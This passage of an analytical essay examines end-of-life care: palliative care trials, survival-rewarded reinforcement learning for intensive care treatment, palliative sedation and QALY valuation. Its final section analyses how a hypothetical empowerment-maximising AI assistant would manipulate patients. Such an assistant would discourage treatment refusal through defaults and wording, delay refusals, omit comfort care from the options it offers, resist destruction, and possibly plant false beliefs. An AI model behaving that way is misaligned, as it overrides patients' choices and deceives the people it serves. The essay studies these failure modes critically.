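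Among patients who had still been active and able to look after themselves, the odds of a better quality of life in the final week were about a third as high for those on chemotherapy as for those not on it. Among sicker patients, chemotherapy made no detectable difference to quality of life that week, and it was not associated with longer survival. But doctors and patients had chosen the treatment, so treated and untreated patients may have differed in other ways.

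A randomised trial gave stronger evidence about the alternative. Temel and colleagues (2010), in *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, assigned 151 newly diagnosed patients to standard cancer care, with or without regular palliative care visits from the start. After 12 weeks, the palliative care group had a better quality of life, and 16% had symptoms of depression, compared with 38% of the others. Only 33% of the palliative care group had aggressive treatment near death, compared with 54% of the others, yet the palliative care group lived longer, with a median survival of 11.6 months compared with 8.9.

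Later trials support the gain in quality of life more consistently than the gain in survival. When Temel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 with 350 patients who had lung or digestive cancers, early palliative care improved quality of life at 24 weeks but not at 12. In the same year, *Early palliative care for adults with advanced cancer*, a review by Haun and colleagues of seven trials with 1,614 patients, found a small improvement in quality of life and no clear difference in survival. In a 2024 trial by Temel and colleagues, patients who had about half as many palliative care visits maintained their quality of life equally well but spent fewer days in hospice care.

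These results distinguish two mistakes that can lead a doctor to give chemotherapy near death: caring too much about survival and overestimating what the drugs will do. An assistant with accurate forecasts would avoid the second mistake even if it maximised only survival. It would recommend palliative care whenever that did not shorten life, so its objective would conflict with a patient's wish for comfort only when treatment prolongs life.

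### How far the precedent applies

The SUPPORT study gives the strongest reason to worry about an AI assistant's objective. Its nurses told doctors what patients wanted, but hospital routines did not depend on the answer, and care went on as before. An assistant could likewise have a perfect record of a patient's wishes and act no differently if its objective gave those wishes no weight. The GAP70+ trial supports the same concern, because its doctors modified treatment equally often whatever patients had said they valued.

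In the Newark case, the team did not refuse the family anything, but it did not bring up comfort care. Software that advises patients could also steer them by leaving out options, without overriding any of their instructions. But an empowerment objective would not have produced the Newark case, because a permanently unconscious patient scores 0 bits. The objective's bias towards survival applies to patients who can still act, most of whom can also suffer.

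The hospital percentages can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would push unwanted treatment, because doctors who keep treating may feel guilty about an error, hope for a recovery, give in to a family or earn a fee, and none of the studies isolates the effect of valuing survival. Judging hospitals by survival also does some good. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, found that after hospitals' results became public, mortality fell in 12 of 22 studies and rose in one.

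The same figures can also leave patients with too little treatment. Qiu and colleagues cite research from New York, where some heart surgeons turned away high-risk patients after the state published each surgeon's death rate. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* cites similar evidence that people whose hearts are failing after a heart attack are less likely to have their arteries reopened in states that publish results. A hospital can protect its score by choosing its patients, but an assistant that serves one person can raise a survival score only by keeping that person alive.

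Mixed motives also restrain hospitals. Most surgeons who know about the 30-day benchmark also answer to their conscience, their colleagues and the patient's family, which may be why the benchmark's effect on the timing of deaths is so hard to detect. Software that maximises a single score has no such restraints unless its designers add them, so algorithms trained with survival as their only reward are, in that respect, a closer precedent for empowerment objectives than any hospital.

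## What do treatment algorithms learn when the reward is survival?

Algorithms trained to maximise survival learn to recommend the treatments after which patients in hospital records most often survived. Their rewards usually leave out pain, disability and a patient's wish to stop treatment. All the results below come from old records or simulations, not from patients treated on an algorithm's advice.

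### From hospital records to a treatment policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. A program that plays a game can learn by trying moves, but it would be unethical to let one experiment on patients, so medical researchers use records of what doctors did and what happened next. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Prediction* that in medicine the state is the patient's condition, the action is a treatment, and the reward marks events as good or bad.

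The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Sepsis is an infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about the doses. The researchers took 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps. They used 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to sort patients' conditions into 750 states. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions.

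From the records, the program estimates how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. It then works backwards from the final outcomes:

value of a treatment = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state, if the best treatments follow

Suppose survival earns 100 points and death loses 100. If 70% of patients in some state survive after a low dose, that dose is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 points, ignoring the discount γ. If 80% survive after a high dose, that dose is worth 60 points, and the program recommends it. A policy is a full set of such recommendations.

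Testing a policy on old records is difficult because the patients received whatever treatment their doctors chose. Researchers give more weight to patients whose treatment happened to be close to what the policy recommends, so the result can depend on very few patients. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* gives an example in which 3,855 patients provided only as much information as a few dozen. The method can also favour a bad policy. Critics of the AI Clinician found that giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' treatment. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain that this comparison used only patients who had needed no drugs, who were the healthiest. They deny that the same bias affected their policy.

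### Plus or minus 100

The AI Clinician's reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had used +15 for surviving the intensive care stay and −15 for dying. They also gave small rewards during treatment for improvements in organ function and in lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. A one-point improvement on the organ-failure score earned 0.125, whereas the difference between surviving and dying was 30. They kept these rewards small so that they would not outweigh survival.

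Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival as the reward because "this is what matters to patients". They had good reason to argue against short-term targets such as blood pressure, since trials have found that improving such numbers can worsen long-term survival. Many people with sepsis can also hope to recover, unlike the patients with incurable cancer who mostly put quality of life first.

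But this reward gives the same 100 points for a patient who goes home well as for one who leaves hospital severely disabled. Suppose one treatment saves 60% of patients but leaves every survivor severely disabled, while another saves 55% and restores them to health. The first averages 20 points per patient and the second 10, so the algorithm recommends the first. Most of the seriously ill patients in Fried and colleagues' survey said they would refuse a treatment that left them severely disabled.

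Pain during the stay doesn't change the reward, and a patient who refuses further treatment and dies peacefully at home on day 60 counts as a complete failure. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that an all-or-nothing reward can't account for secondary aims, such as a shorter hospital stay.

Newer designs still put survival first. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an algorithm on 11,378 patients to set the calories, protein and water in tube feeding. The algorithm receives +15 for survival and −15 for death, plus smaller rewards for keeping blood glucose, phosphate and sodium in range. In a typical stay, these extra rewards add up to about 3 points, a fifth of the survival reward. The researchers kept the share small because the policy gave survival less priority when they tried larger shares. They estimate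 that mortality would be 18.8% under their policy, compared with 22.8% under the doctors' decisions. That would be a large benefit, but the estimate is inferred from old patient records.

### Patients who stopped treatment

Some deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withdraw treatment, and an algorithm can overestimate how many of them the withdrawal caused. Suppose 100 patients are recorded as being in the same state. Eighty continue treatment, and half of them die. The other 20 are closer to death, choose comfort care, and all die. Stopping treatment then appears to raise mortality from 50% to 100%, even if most of the 20 would have died anyway.

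Researchers could exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn, but published exclusion criteria often don't mention them. Raghu and colleagues excluded patients who received no fluids or had too much missing data. *MEDR*, a 2026 sepsis study by Xu, Habib and colleagues, lists missing data and short stays as reasons for exclusion. Neither study's criteria include withdrawal of treatment.

Leaving these patients out would remove the bias, but the algorithm would then have no examples of people who chose to stop. Tan and colleagues' feeding algorithm also lacks examples of stopping, because they used only data from periods when patients were being fed. Every action includes some calories, protein and water, so the algorithm can recommend less food but can't recommend stopping, even though tube feeding can make a dying patient more uncomfortable.

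### Pain against death

One recent study put pain and death into the same reward. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used records of 47,144 intensive care stays by 30,087 adults. Their algorithm recommends hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative: propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The reward for each hour is

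reward = −*w*(pain) × (1/*T*) × (pain score / maximum score) − *w*(death) × *D*

*T* is the length of the stay in hours. *D* is 1 in the last hour if the patient died during the stay or within 30 days of discharge, and 0 otherwise. The two weights, *w*(pain) and *w*(death), set how much each term matters. Because of the division by *T*, the hourly pain penalties add up to the patient's average pain:

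total for the stay = −*w*(pain) × average pain − *w*(death) × (1 if the patient died)

The researchers trained two policies. They gave death a weight of 0 in the pain-only policy and ten times the weight of pain in the joint policy. Both policies also had to stay close to doctors' usual doses. The researchers then measured how closely the doctors' actual doses agreed with each policy in the 20% of stays they had kept out of training.

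Patients whose treatment resembled either policy tended to have less pain. Mortality was higher among patients whose treatment agreed more closely with the pain-only policy (correlation 0.119) and lower among those whose treatment agreed more closely with the joint policy (correlation −0.316). The policies differed most for patients with several other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy raised opioid doses and held back propofol, while the joint policy lowered opioid doses and relied more on propofol.

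Leaving survival out of the reward is risky. The pain-only reward does not penalise a patient's death, so an algorithm could favour doses that make patients comfortable in intensive care and kill them a few weeks later, which would be a terrible policy for someone likely to recover.

However, the results are associations, and Romero-Hernández and Camara call them preliminary and modest in size. Doctors may give more opioids to patients who are already dying, and the study does not mention excluding patients in comfort care. Treatment that resembled the pain-only policy could therefore be associated with higher mortality without causing it. Another reason for caution is that agreement with the joint policy was more strongly associated with low pain than agreement with the policy designed only to reduce pain. This could happen if the joint policy's doses resembled those given to healthier patients,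 or if propofol left some patients too sedated to report pain.

### What a weight of ten means

If pain has a weight of 1, the total is −1 for a patient who survives but has the worst possible pain in every hour of the stay, and −10 for a patient who feels no pain but dies. No amount of pain relief can therefore make up for a death that treatment would certainly have prevented.

Under this reward, removing the worst possible pain for a whole stay justifies a rise of up to 10 percentage points in the risk of death. The reward also favours a treatment that raises average pain from 2 to 7 out of 10 if it improves the chance of survival by more than 5 percentage points. Many patients who expect to recover would accept that extra pain, but a patient who has had enough of intensive care might not. The reward applies the same exchange rate between pain and survival to both.

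Romero-Hernández and Camara set that rate without asking patients. They tried several weights and chose their final settings by measures of how well the neural networks fitted the data.

The discount also changes the rate, probably more than anyone intended. During training, each hour counts for 1% less than the one before. As measured from admission, the penalty for a death at the end of a three-day stay is about seven times the penalty for constant maximum pain, rather than ten times. At 15 days the two penalties are about equal, and in longer stays the penalty for pain is larger. These figures follow from the published settings and show that the discount can reverse a priority the designers stated explicitly.

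If a patient will die soon whatever doctors do, every treatment receives the penalty for death, and only pain and the discount can make their total rewards differ. The joint reward could then favour strong pain relief, including the sedation that some dying patients need.

### Does a survival reward lead to more treatment?

The evidence that survival rewards produce more aggressive treatment is mixed. In Komorowski and colleagues' test data, the AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time, but it recommended less fluid on average. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave neither vasopressors nor fluid about 25% of the time, and every algorithm chose that option less often.

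In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested different rewards using data from 7,956 patients with sepsis. Their standard reward was the hour-by-hour change in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. The longer-term rewards combined survival time, weighted differently in each, with organ function at the end of the stay. The algorithm chose high doses of fluid more often with every longer-term reward. With a weight of 100 on survival time, it chose the maximum dose 40% of the time.

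The standard reward was also based on survival, so these results don't show that giving survival more weight makes an algorithm more aggressive. The longer-term rewards came later and were harder to learn from, and the resulting policies varied more when training was repeated from different random starting points. Other technical choices had similar effects. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the patient's state, the algorithm recommended vasopressors or fluids at every step, probably because it could not account for the cumulative harm of repeated doses.

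Some algorithms recommend too little treatment for the sickest patients. Raghu and colleagues' policy did this, which they attributed to a shortage of severe cases. Riachi and colleagues report another explanation. Nearly all the sickest patients in the records had received intensive treatment, and the reward penalised their high organ-failure scores. The algorithm therefore associated intensive treatment with low rewards, and it had few equally sick patients without that treatment for comparison.

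### Why survival is a poor training signal

Xu and colleagues argue that survival alone is a poor reward for training an algorithm, even if survival is the aim. Because a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, an algorithm that receives only the final result can credit or blame the wrong decisions. They call this "superstitious learning". They also object to long follow-up, because an algorithm penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilising the patient and sending them home was a mistake.

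Their alternative, medR, uses a language model to write a reward function for each disease:

reward = γ × next health score − current health score − λ × intensity of treatment

The health score rises as measurements such as heart rate return to normal, and it gives less weight to old measurements. The last term makes the algorithm prefer the gentler of two treatments that have the same effect, with λ setting how strongly. The researchers use survival to check and select reward functions, but not as a reward. They compared the policies on sepsis, breathing machines and kidney replacement, and higher scores are better:

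| | Sepsis | Breathing machine | Kidney replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained only on survival (±100) | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| medR, with GPT-4 writing the reward | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The survival-only policy scored worst of the trained policies on the first two tasks and about as well as medR on the third. But the scores come from another reward function written by a language model, not from counting deaths. A policy trained on survival may score badly partly because this function measures something other than survival, so the scores are less convincing than the argument about credit and blame.

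The penalty for treatment intensity is the closest any of these intensive care designs comes to counting treatment burden. However, it depends on the dose, not the patient's experience, so a small but agonising intervention would receive little penalty.

### Weights from the patient

A questionnaire could replace the designers' weights with the patient's own. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, propose a method for choices between effective treatment and fewer side effects. Patients answer questions about what matters to them, and a statistical model estimates a hidden preference, *H*, from the pattern of answers. A standard formula, Φ, turns *H* into a weight between 0 and 1:

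value of a treatment = Φ(*H*) × effectiveness + (1 − Φ(*H*)) × freedom from side effects

An *H* of 0 gives the two outcomes equal weight. An *H* of 1 gives effectiveness a weight of 0.84, and an *H* of −1 gives it 0.16. Patients can answer again before each new decision, so their weights can change during an illness.

We can apply the same formula to the invented case by measuring effectiveness as the share of 12 months survived (1 for intensive care and 0.42 for comfort care) and using the quality weights (0.2 and 0.55) for the other outcome.

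| Weight on survival | Intensive care | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The recommendation changes from comfort care to intensive care when the weight a patient gives to survival rises above 0.375.

Zhong and Wang tested APP-RL only on simulated patients. With one decision between two treatments, it chose the better treatment for 87.1% of patients after training on 300 and for 96.6% after training on 1,000. An earlier method that also used preferences did so for 70.6% and 77.3%. With two successive decisions among three treatments each, APP-RL chose the best treatment both times for 81.6% to 93.5% of patients, compared with about 11% by chance.

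Those tests do not show that the method tailors treatment to each person's values. Preferences affect which rule the algorithm learns, but the finished rule sorts patients by their other characteristics. In the single-decision tests, two patients with opposite answers but the same other characteristics would get the same recommendation. The simulated patients' best treatment also did not depend on their preferences. Designers could tailor the recommendations by letting the rule use the answers directly, which the general method allows. Even then, a weight would only make survival count for less, whereas a patient's refusal is meant to be final.

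### How close is the comparison with empowerment?

A survival reward and an empowerment objective both lack a term for how life feels, but they treat disability differently. The table compares five conditions a patient could be in 90 days after admission.

| Condition at 90 days | AI Clinician's reward | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Well and at home | +100 | High |
| At home with the same options, in severe pain | +100 | Equally high |
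| Awake but dependent on a breathing machine | +100 | Low |
| Permanently unconscious | +100 | 0 |
| Dead | −100 | 0 |

The survival reward does not penalize dependence on a breathing machine, but such dependence lowers empowerment. An assistant with an empowerment objective might therefore avoid some disabling treatments that an algorithm trained on survival would recommend.

The AI Clinician and empowerment objectives penalize death for different reasons. The AI Clinician's designers chose survival as the goal and assigned it a numerical reward, so anyone who disagrees can see the number and argue for another. An empowerment objective has no such number because its penalty for death follows from the formula.

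Empowerment can also give more weight to extra time than a survival reward does. In the invented case, the AI Clinician's reward is +100 for both plans, whereas total empowerment, measured in bits, rises with every further month of intensive care.

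## How should relief that dulls consciousness or shortens life be valued?

Making a dying patient unconscious can be a benefit if the waking hours would be worse than nothing, and it probably shortens most patients' lives by little or nothing. An empowerment objective still penalizes it, because an unconscious patient can't influence anything. QALY calculations give conflicting answers, because health economists have no agreed value for time spent unconscious.

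### Palliative sedation

Palliative sedation means lowering a dying patient's consciousness with drugs to relieve symptoms that nothing else relieves. Surges, Brunsch and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* that it precedes 10% to 18% of deaths among palliative care patients in Europe. Its use varies widely between countries and between institutions.

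Doctors call suffering refractory when no other method is likely to relieve it soon enough without unacceptable side effects. They judge whether they have anything else to offer, and the patient judges whether the suffering is tolerable. The European framework also accepts existential distress as a reason for sedation, but it recommends that palliative care experts first assess the patient thoroughly, because such distress can change quickly and people sometimes adapt to it. Doctors may also sedate patients in emergencies such as massive bleeding, or when taking them off a ventilator is likely to cause distress.

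Light sedation leaves a patient drowsy but still able to respond, while deep sedation makes them unconscious. Either can be intermittent, with a planned awakening, or continuous. Surges and colleagues recommend the lowest dose that brings relief, and continuous deep sedation only when lighter or intermittent sedation has not given enough relief. For midazolam, the usual first choice, the starting dose for deep sedation is two to four times the dose for light sedation.

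In euthanasia, a doctor gives a lethal dose to end the patient's life. In palliative sedation, the doctor adjusts the dose to the symptoms, and the team checks the patient every 20 minutes until the sedation is adequate. Where possible, the team interrupts the sedation to reassess the situation with the patient. In the panel's final vote, 88% agreed that the aim of palliative sedation is to relieve suffering, not to shorten life.

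National guidelines are broadly similar. The revised Swiss recommendations, *Palliative sedation*, describe sedation as an ethically acceptable way to spare patients the conscious experience of intolerable suffering. In Germany, experts and patient representatives approved the 66 recommendations in *Expert-approved best practice recommendations on the use of sedative drugs*.

### Does it shorten life?

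Marco Maltoni and colleagues (2012) reviewed 11 studies covering about 1,800 patients, roughly a third of whom were sedated, and found no evidence that sedated patients died sooner. In Japan, Isseki Maeda and colleagues (2016) followed 1,827 patients with advanced cancer, 269 of whom received continuous deep sedation. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that sedated patients died at almost the same rate as the others, with a margin of error from 13% lower to 17% higher.

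These results make a large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out a loss of up to a day or two. Sedation usually starts shortly before death. In *Survival Outcomes in Palliative Sedation Based on Referring Versus On-Call Physician Prescription*, half the patients at a Spanish hospital died within 25 hours of the start of sedation. A study that measures survival in weeks could easily miss a small change in those last hours.

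Newer research has the same weakness. *Propofol for palliative sedation*, a review of one of the stronger sedatives, found that survival varied considerably between studies, but the differences between sedated and unsedated patients were small and not statistically significant. In one study, patients lived longer with intermittent sedation than with continuous sedation, probably because those who needed continuous sedation were already sicker. This bias makes sedation look more dangerous than it is. An opposite bias makes it look safer, because patients who die suddenly don't live long enough to be sedated.

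A randomised trial could remove both biases, but the control group would have to endure symptoms that nothing else relieves. *Sedation at the end of life*, a nationwide Austrian study, calls such a trial unethical for that reason. It also acknowledges that its own data, collected from old records, can neither prove nor disprove that sedation shortens life.

Deep sedation carries some risk. *How to measure the effects and potential adverse events of palliative sedation?* describes a study in which breathing paused in 4 of 18 deeply sedated patients, compared with 1 of 32 whose dose was matched to their symptoms. The researchers judged that no death was probably or definitely due to the drugs. A deeply sedated patient also cannot drink, so someone who might have lived for several weeks could die of dehydration first. Surges and colleagues therefore want doctors to decide about fluids separately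 from sedation.

The evidence on opioids is similar, though the dose matters more. Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns (2003) reviewed the use of opioids and sedatives at the end of life and found no good evidence that appropriate doses hasten death. Opioids are also used to relieve breathlessness, and Magnus Ekström and colleagues (2014) followed about 2,200 Swedish patients with severe lung disease who were on long-term oxygen. Low doses were not associated with higher mortality, but higher doses were associated with a 21% higher death rate, perhaps because sicker patients needed more of the drug. Surges and colleagues advise against using opioids to sedate patients.

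### Double effect

Suppose a dose of morphine would relieve a patient's breathlessness but might also bring death closer. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, permits the dose if it meets four conditions:

- Giving the drug is not wrong in itself.
- The doctor intends the relief and only foresees the risk of death.
- The relief does not come about through the patient's death.
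- The relief is important enough to justify the risk.

A lethal injection fails the second and third conditions, because the doctor intends the death and uses it to end the suffering. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Vacco v. Quill*, where it accepted that painkillers may sometimes hasten death even though the doctor intends only to ease pain.

One objection is that intentions are hard to separate, because "intending" a result can mean either aiming at it or knowingly bringing it about. Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010), in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation*, argued that the framework's 2009 version overlooked this ambiguity and did not adequately explain how continuous deep sedation differs from "slow euthanasia". In a Japanese survey cited in *The Attitudes of Indian Palliative-care Nurses and Physicians to Pain Control*,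 17% of cancer and palliative care doctors considered sedation practically indistinguishable from acts that hasten death.

The dose gives some evidence of intention. A doctor who wants to relieve symptoms would raise it in small steps and stop once the patient is comfortable, rather than give far more than the symptoms require. But two doctors could follow the same careful procedure and give identical care while one of them privately hoped for an early death, so the doctrine is more useful for judging doctors than for judging what is good for a patient.

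### Is losing consciousness a harm in itself?

Deep sedation brings relief by making the patient unconscious, so the doctor must intend the unconsciousness. The doctrine therefore doesn't excuse it in the way it excuses a risk of death. If unconsciousness is a serious harm, sedation fails the third condition even when it doesn't shorten life.

Some of the Indian nurses and doctors in the study of attitudes regarded deep sedation as a serious harm because the patient can no longer talk to anyone. The study argues that this loss can be acceptable, since some patients may be better off deeply sedated. The European panel considers the probable loss of contact a reason to think carefully and to keep sedation as light as possible.

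How much a patient loses through sedation depends on what they would experience if awake. Someone who could spend the afternoon talking with a daughter loses a great deal. If the patient is too agitated to recognise her, that conversation may already be impossible, and sedation then mainly removes distress.

### Four last days

Suppose the patient in the invented case chose comfort care and now has four days left. The patient is severely agitated, and only deep sedation would help. They have 1 bit of empowerment each day if awake and 0 bits if sedated. Sedation does not change the time of death.

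The table gives two versions of the waking days, one with moderate pain and one with extreme pain. In both, the patient is confined to bed, unable to wash or do any usual activities, and extremely anxious. The quality weights are average answers from the 1993 British survey. *Age and Utilities* (Cubi-Molla, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports them as −0.386 with moderate pain and −0.543 with extreme pain. The table shows QALY totals as days of full health.

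| | Awake, moderate pain | Awake, extreme pain | Sedated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed empowerment, in bits | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Goal-based power, total penalty (lower is better) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| QALYs, unconscious time at −0.402 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| QALYs, unconscious time at 0 | −1.5 | −2.2 | 0 |

Both empowerment objectives score keeping the patient awake above sedation, however bad the pain. If agitation had already reduced the patient's empowerment to zero, they would score the two equally. An assistant maximising empowerment might still favour making sedation available, because being able to ask for it is an extra option, yet oppose giving it whenever a patient asked. The reward used to train Romero-Hernández and Camara's sedation-dosing algorithm has the opposite gap, since it penalises pain and death but not loss of consciousness.

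The deprivation account gives a simpler answer. Nagel's example of the twenty-year coma implies that unconscious time is neither good nor bad for the person. Sedation is then better than being awake if the four waking days would be bad on balance, and worse if they would be good.

### What is an unconscious day worth?

The QALY result depends on how being unconscious is valued, and British valuation work in the 1990s gave it a strange value. Kind and Williams (2004), in *Measuring success in health care*, explain that "unconscious" and "dead" are two states outside the EQ-5D questionnaire. Respondents to the 1993 survey ranked both alongside the ordinary states.

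The usual British value for being unconscious is −0.402, well below the value for death. *Simvastatin for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Agus, Hulme and colleagues, 2017) used it for patients on ventilators, as earlier trials had done. At that value, sedating the patient who has moderate pain slightly lowers the total. The difference is smaller than the survey's sampling error, so sedation and no sedation effectively tie, which is still an odd result for a treatment that ends severe agitation.

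This is probably largely because the survey asked respondents to imagine each state lasting ten years, followed by death. Ten years of unconsciousness might mean prolonged tube feeding and a family unable to grieve or move on. Four days of sedation at the end of life involve little of this, but the QALY formula gives a day of unconsciousness the same value in both cases.

Other methods give other values. *Cost-Effectiveness of α2 Agonists for Intravenous Sedation in Patients With Critical Illness*, a trial analysis, gave patients a starting value of 0. In a Singapore survey, *Do chronic disease patients value generic health states differently*, people without chronic illness rated "unconscious" almost as low as "dead" (11.8 points versus 9.4). If a nurse filled in the questionnaire for a sedated patient, ticking the worst answers for movement, washing and activities but no pain or anxiety,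 the 1990s weights would give a value of 0.03. A fully conscious person with locked-in syndrome and no pain or anxiety would get the same value.

The value assigned to unconsciousness often makes no difference to the comparison in drug trials. All the patients in Agus and colleagues' trial were unconscious at the start, so replacing −0.402 with 0 would add 0.10 QALYs to the average in each group and leave the drug's advantage at 0.064. With palliative sedation, only one of the two options involves being unconscious, so the value affects the comparison.

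A negative value also has the alarming implication that killing a sedated patient at once would score best. If each sedated day subtracts 0.4 of a healthy day, the total is higher the sooner the patient dies. With a value of 0, the QALY formula gives four days of deep sedation the same score as immediate death. Summed empowerment also scores both the same, at 0 bits. None of these calculations accounts for what the doctor does and why, which distinguishes sedation from euthanasia.

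### When relief does cost time

For a patient who stays awake, relief and length of life can conflict more directly. Imagine a painkiller that raises the quality weight from 0.2 to 0.55 but shortens the patient's last ten days to nine, with 3 bits of influence a day either way:

Without the drug: 10 × 0.2 = 2 days of full health, and 10 × 3 = 30 bits

With the drug: 9 × 0.55 = 5 days of full health, and 9 × 3 = 27 bits

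Taking the drug scores much higher in QALYs than going without it, and most people in pain would also strongly prefer to take it. But taking it scores lower on summed empowerment, and would do so even if the drug shortened life by only an hour.

### What patients and families want

Many patients want to be both comfortable and alert. Karen Steinhauser and colleagues (2000) asked seriously ill Americans, bereaved relatives and doctors what mattered at the end of life. Being mentally aware was important to 92% of the patients but only 65% of the doctors, so a doctor may be wrong to assume that a drowsy patient is content. When patients had to rank their priorities, on average they put freedom from pain above awareness.

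Some people differ from the average ranking and would accept pain to stay alert. They might put off a higher dose so that they can finish a conversation, pray or recognise a grandchild. For such a patient, a day awake in pain can be worth more than a day asleep, so using the general public's quality weights would lead to the wrong choice. An empowerment objective would lead to the right one, but it would also favour keeping a patient awake who was begging to sleep.

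Families' views are also mixed. Tatsuya Morita and colleagues (2004) surveyed 185 Japanese families who had each had a relative die under sedation. Of these, 78% were satisfied with the treatment, but 25% reported serious emotional distress about it. The families said that just over half of the patients had explicitly asked for sedation.

Surges and colleagues recommend discussing sedation before a crisis, recording what the patient wants, and giving relatives the chance to say goodbye. The timing matters because agitation and confusion can remove a patient's capacity to decide. If the patient has said in advance whether one more lucid hour is worth the pain, the doctor has information that no general scale contains.

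## Would an empowerment assistant press treatment on patients who refuse it?

An empowerment assistant would probably press treatment on patients who refuse it, if the treatment left them with some influence and the assistant looked far enough ahead. Under an empowerment objective, the right to refuse treatment is one more option, but a refusal that shortens life loses every option that would have followed. The assistant therefore scores highest when patients are able to refuse treatment but accept it. The evidence comes from formulas, proofs about toy problems and a video game, not from patients.

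### Having the option and using it

Suppose the patient in the invented case is about to start repeated intensive care, which leaves four possible outcomes to choose between each month, or 2 bits of empowerment. The assistant first decides whether the patient will also be able to stop treatment and go home. This fifth outcome would raise the patient's empowerment to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the assistant allows it, the patient then decides whether to stop.

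| | Summed bits (higher is better) | Goal-based power, total penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No right to stop treatment | 24 | 3.0 |
| Right to stop, never used | 27.9 | 2.4 |
| Right to stop, used at once | 20 | 7.3 |

In the second column, death counts as a lasting state. On both measures, a patient who has the right but doesn't use it scores better than one who never had it, while a patient who uses it at once scores worse.

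An assistant deciding whether to grant the right therefore has to estimate how likely the patient is to use it. With summed bits, granting it raises the expected total only if that probability is below 49%. With goal-based power, the limit is 12%. The patient's reasons for stopping don't affect either limit.

Effective empowerment depends on what people actually do, so a right that the patient never uses adds nothing to it. A patient who is certain to refuse treatment scores 0 bits for that decision, because a fully predictable action carries no information. This leads to the strange result that the formula attributes less influence to patients the more firmly they refuse.

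### How it could discourage refusal

Even if the law requires the assistant to leave the choice open, the assistant can still raise its score by making refusal less likely. In the invented case, every 10-percentage-point fall in the probability of refusal adds 0.8 bits to the expected total. An assistant that tried different forms, timings and wordings would settle on those that led to fewer refusals, even if no designer had programmed it to manipulate patients.

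Defaults are one way to press treatment on patients. In the trial by Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, ticking life extension on the form in advance lowered the share of patients who chose comfort care from 61% to 43%. If the invented patient's chance of refusing were 61%, offering the choice would yield an expected 23.1 bits, less than the 24 from withholding it. At 43%, offering it would yield 24.5. An assistant maximising summed bits would therefore offer the choice only if life extension were already ticked on the form.

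The assistant also has a reason to delay carrying out a refusal. Each extra month the patient spends in intensive care first adds 2.3 bits to the assistant's objective, if waiting does not shorten the patient's time at home.

The assistant could also leave out information about some options. Heitzig and Potham prove how many options their assistant would offer. With their suggested settings, it would offer about six to someone who chooses fairly reliably and two to someone who makes many more mistakes. A shorter menu may suit a tired or confused patient. But the proof assumes that all the options are equally good for the future, so it doesn't show which ones the assistant would drop. If the assistant gives weight to the patient's later power, comfort care is an obvious candidate for omission.

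### What Heitzig and Potham prove

Heitzig and Potham derive several behaviours from their objective. They prove some of them for simplified situations and offer the others as hypotheses.

| Behaviour | Status |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited menu | Proved for one person making one choice |
| Asks for confirmation, then obeys | Proved for an assistant that ignores future power |
| Commits itself in advance to a way of acting | Proved for one fully rational person |
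| Lets people pause it but not destroy it | Derived for most settings, partly by approximation and simulation |
| Provides means of self-harm only if it expects people not to use them | Hypothesis |
| Follows social norms | Hypothesis |
| Gives people false beliefs about what others will do | Hypothesis |

The confirmation result is the most relevant to refusal. A person wants the assistant to do either A or B, but each time it asks, there is some probability that they give the wrong answer. The assistant decides in advance how many identical answers in a row it will require, and starts again if the answers differ. Requiring more answers prevents more mistakes but takes more time.

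With a 10% mistake rate and a 1% discount per step, one answer gives the person a score of 0.89 for getting what they want. Two answers in a row raise the score to 0.96, and further repetition lowers it. The assistant therefore asks for confirmation once and then obeys. This is reasonable, and a good doctor would also check before switching off a breathing machine.

The same formula can become oppressive when the assistant believes that a patient is confused. With a 30% mistake rate and a discount of 0.1%, the formula requires five identical answers in a row. A patient with that mistake rate would manage this in 17% of attempts, so the assistant would ask about 29 questions on average before acting.

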